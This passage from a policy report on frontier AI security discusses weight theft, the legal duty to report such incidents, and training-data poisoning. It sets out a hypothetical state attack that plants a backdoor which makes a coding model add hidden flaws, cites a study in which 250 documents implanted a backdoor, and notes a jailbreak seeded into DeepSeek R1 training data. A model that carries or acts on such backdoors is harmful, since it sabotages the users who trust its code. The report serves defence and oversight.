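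A large collection of unrepaired flaws is also worth stealing. In the Rodriguez and Harris interview, Nevo says hackers can break into the channels used to report flaws and read each report as it arrives. Anthropic's collection holds tens of thousands of unpublished entries, and an egress limit would not protect them, so a lab with such a programme needs to guard the reports separately from the weights.

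The head start is harder to arrange for other dangers. Engineers can patch a web browser in days, but vaccines and protective equipment take much longer.

### Altering a model instead of stealing it

An intruder with lasting access may prefer to change the next model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine this in 2028, when AI agents write nearly all new code at American technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers trick several engineers at an AI company into giving up their logins. They leave the weights alone and study the programs that filter the company's training data, work out what data would get past them, and put large amounts of it in public code repositories.

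The company collects the poisoned code and trains on it. The resulting model works normally, except that it adds subtle security flaws when it detects signs of American software. Banks, government agencies and military contractors install code the model has written. Nine months later the company discovers the problem, and nobody can tell which of the code the model wrote in that time is safe.

Egress limits would not have prevented this, because the intruders took only a description of the filters. It is uncertain whether the poison would have so precise an effect. Banerjee and Aarne concede that attackers who poison public data can't control which of that data a lab selects or exactly what the model learns from it.

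An attacker may need to poison only a little of a model's training data. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic and AISI found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, in models with 600 million weights and in models with 13 billion. The number of documents needed was nearly the same at both sizes. By Banerjee and Aarne's estimates, those documents contain about 287,000 tokens, and developers train a model on roughly 20 tokens per weight. The poison would then make up about 0.002 per cent of the smaller model's data and 0.0001 per cent of the larger one's.

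The experiment's crude backdoor made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Nobody has shown that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to write subtly flawed code for chosen victims. But simple poisoning has worked outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put text in public code collections that DeepSeek used to train R1. The text gave users a way around the model's safety rules.

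Filters make poisoning harder, but a state could still do it. If a filter caught 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents, an attacker would need 250,000 of them instead of 250. A state could produce that many, and they would still be only about 0.0003 per cent of the 100 trillion tokens that Banerjee and Aarne assume for a very large model. A stricter filter would also throw away good data, and wrongly rejecting 1 per cent would lose the lab a trillion tokens.

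| What an intruder changes | How the lab can check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | Filters, tested with known bad samples that they should catch | Poison designed by someone who has read the filters |
| Private data for the last stages of training | Storage that nobody can overwrite; two people approve changes; records of each item's source | Examples that look harmless even to a checker who knows how the attack works |
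| Filtering and training code | Two approvals and a tamper-evident log for each change | Two insiders working together |
| Finished weights | A signed digital fingerprint, compared again while the model is in use | A forged signature, if the intruder has the signing key |
| Weights during training | Comparing the model's error rate with that of earlier saved versions | Slow changes that leave the error rate normal |

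Fingerprints work less well during training because the weights keep changing, so there is no fixed version to compare. Banerjee and Aarne suggest developing training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly. They would also like labs to save the model and its data at each step, but recognise that this would take enormous storage. It would also give thieves more copies to steal. A lab could instead keep a fingerprint of every version, at a few dozen bytes each, and lock only a few full copies away offline.

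When a lab finds an intruder, it has to work out when they arrived and recheck all the data, code and models they could have altered since. If they had been inside for five years, like some of Volt Typhoon's hackers, this could include every model the lab sells. Testing a model's answers is unlikely to reveal a backdoor if the lab doesn't know its trigger. Examining the model's weights can work better, but it takes a lot of resources and isn't reliable.

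Users may therefore have to limit a suspect model's permissions and monitor its work, as they would with a suspect employee. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use each to check the others' work.

### Does the law require a lab to report a theft?

California's SB 53 gives large frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), accessing, changing or stealing a frontier model's weights without authorisation counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A state that quietly copied a model and used it for spying would probably not trigger that provision. A shorter deadline applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or injury, but this seems only to speed up reports that are already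 required.

New York's RAISE Act was originally broader than California's law. The 2025 bill covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", in the law firm Willkie's (2025) summary. The theft of a model that could help to build a biological weapon would fit that description. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. It aligns some key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so a lab can't assume that a theft without injuries still counts. The 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's. It applies to covered frontier developers whatever their revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

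The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further. It lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights, separately from deaths and injuries, and asks for a first report within five days. As worded, it would require signatories to report a theft even if no one had yet misused the model.

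The European approach makes more sense, because an early report is most useful while the government can still warn people. But it doesn't settle when the deadline starts. A lab that thinks there is a 17 per cent chance of theft hasn't clearly discovered a theft. If the deadline starts only at confirmation, a lab can avoid reporting by not investigating. Legislators could require a confidential notice once a lab has a reasonable suspicion. In the earlier example, five labs would together send the government about one false alarm a year.

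### Does planning for a leak excuse weak security?

A lab that boasts of its response plan might spend less on security. It could also tell regulators that theft is inevitable and that it is prepared. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 5 per cent and a good plan would cut the harm from a theft by a fifth. If the plan made the lab careless enough for the chance to rise above 6.25 per cent, the expected harm would be greater than with no plan.

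Most of the preparations don't pose this risk, because they also make theft harder. These include deleting spare copies, keeping good logs and giving someone authority to cut the connection. Spending on software repairs is more likely to compete with the security budget. But Glasswing's backlog gives a lab little reason to think it could repair the damage after a theft, and a regulator can ask for the security level and the response plan separately.

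Some people would go further and say that labs should not train certain models until they can protect them. The argument is strongest for models whose theft would do irreparable harm, such as one that could design a new pathogen or give a hostile government a lasting lead in automated research. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is a small step in this direction.

The main argument against waiting is that a less careful lab may train a similar model anyway, and the thief can steal that one. The careful lab would also lose a tool for defence, since Anthropic could run Glasswing only because it had trained Mythos Preview. Delaney and Acharya call the months before a release an "adaptation buffer", when defenders can use a model to find and fix flaws before the public has it. Defenders lose that time if someone steals the model on the first day.

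A lab has options between using a model freely and never training it. It can test the model at intervals during training for the abilities it fears most, and agree beforehand to stop and put the weights on encrypted drives in a vault if one appears before the secure facility is ready. Weights are much easier to guard when they aren't in use. The lab can also store or delete a model it has replaced, because a model that could help someone make a weapon is still dangerous to lose after customers have moved on.
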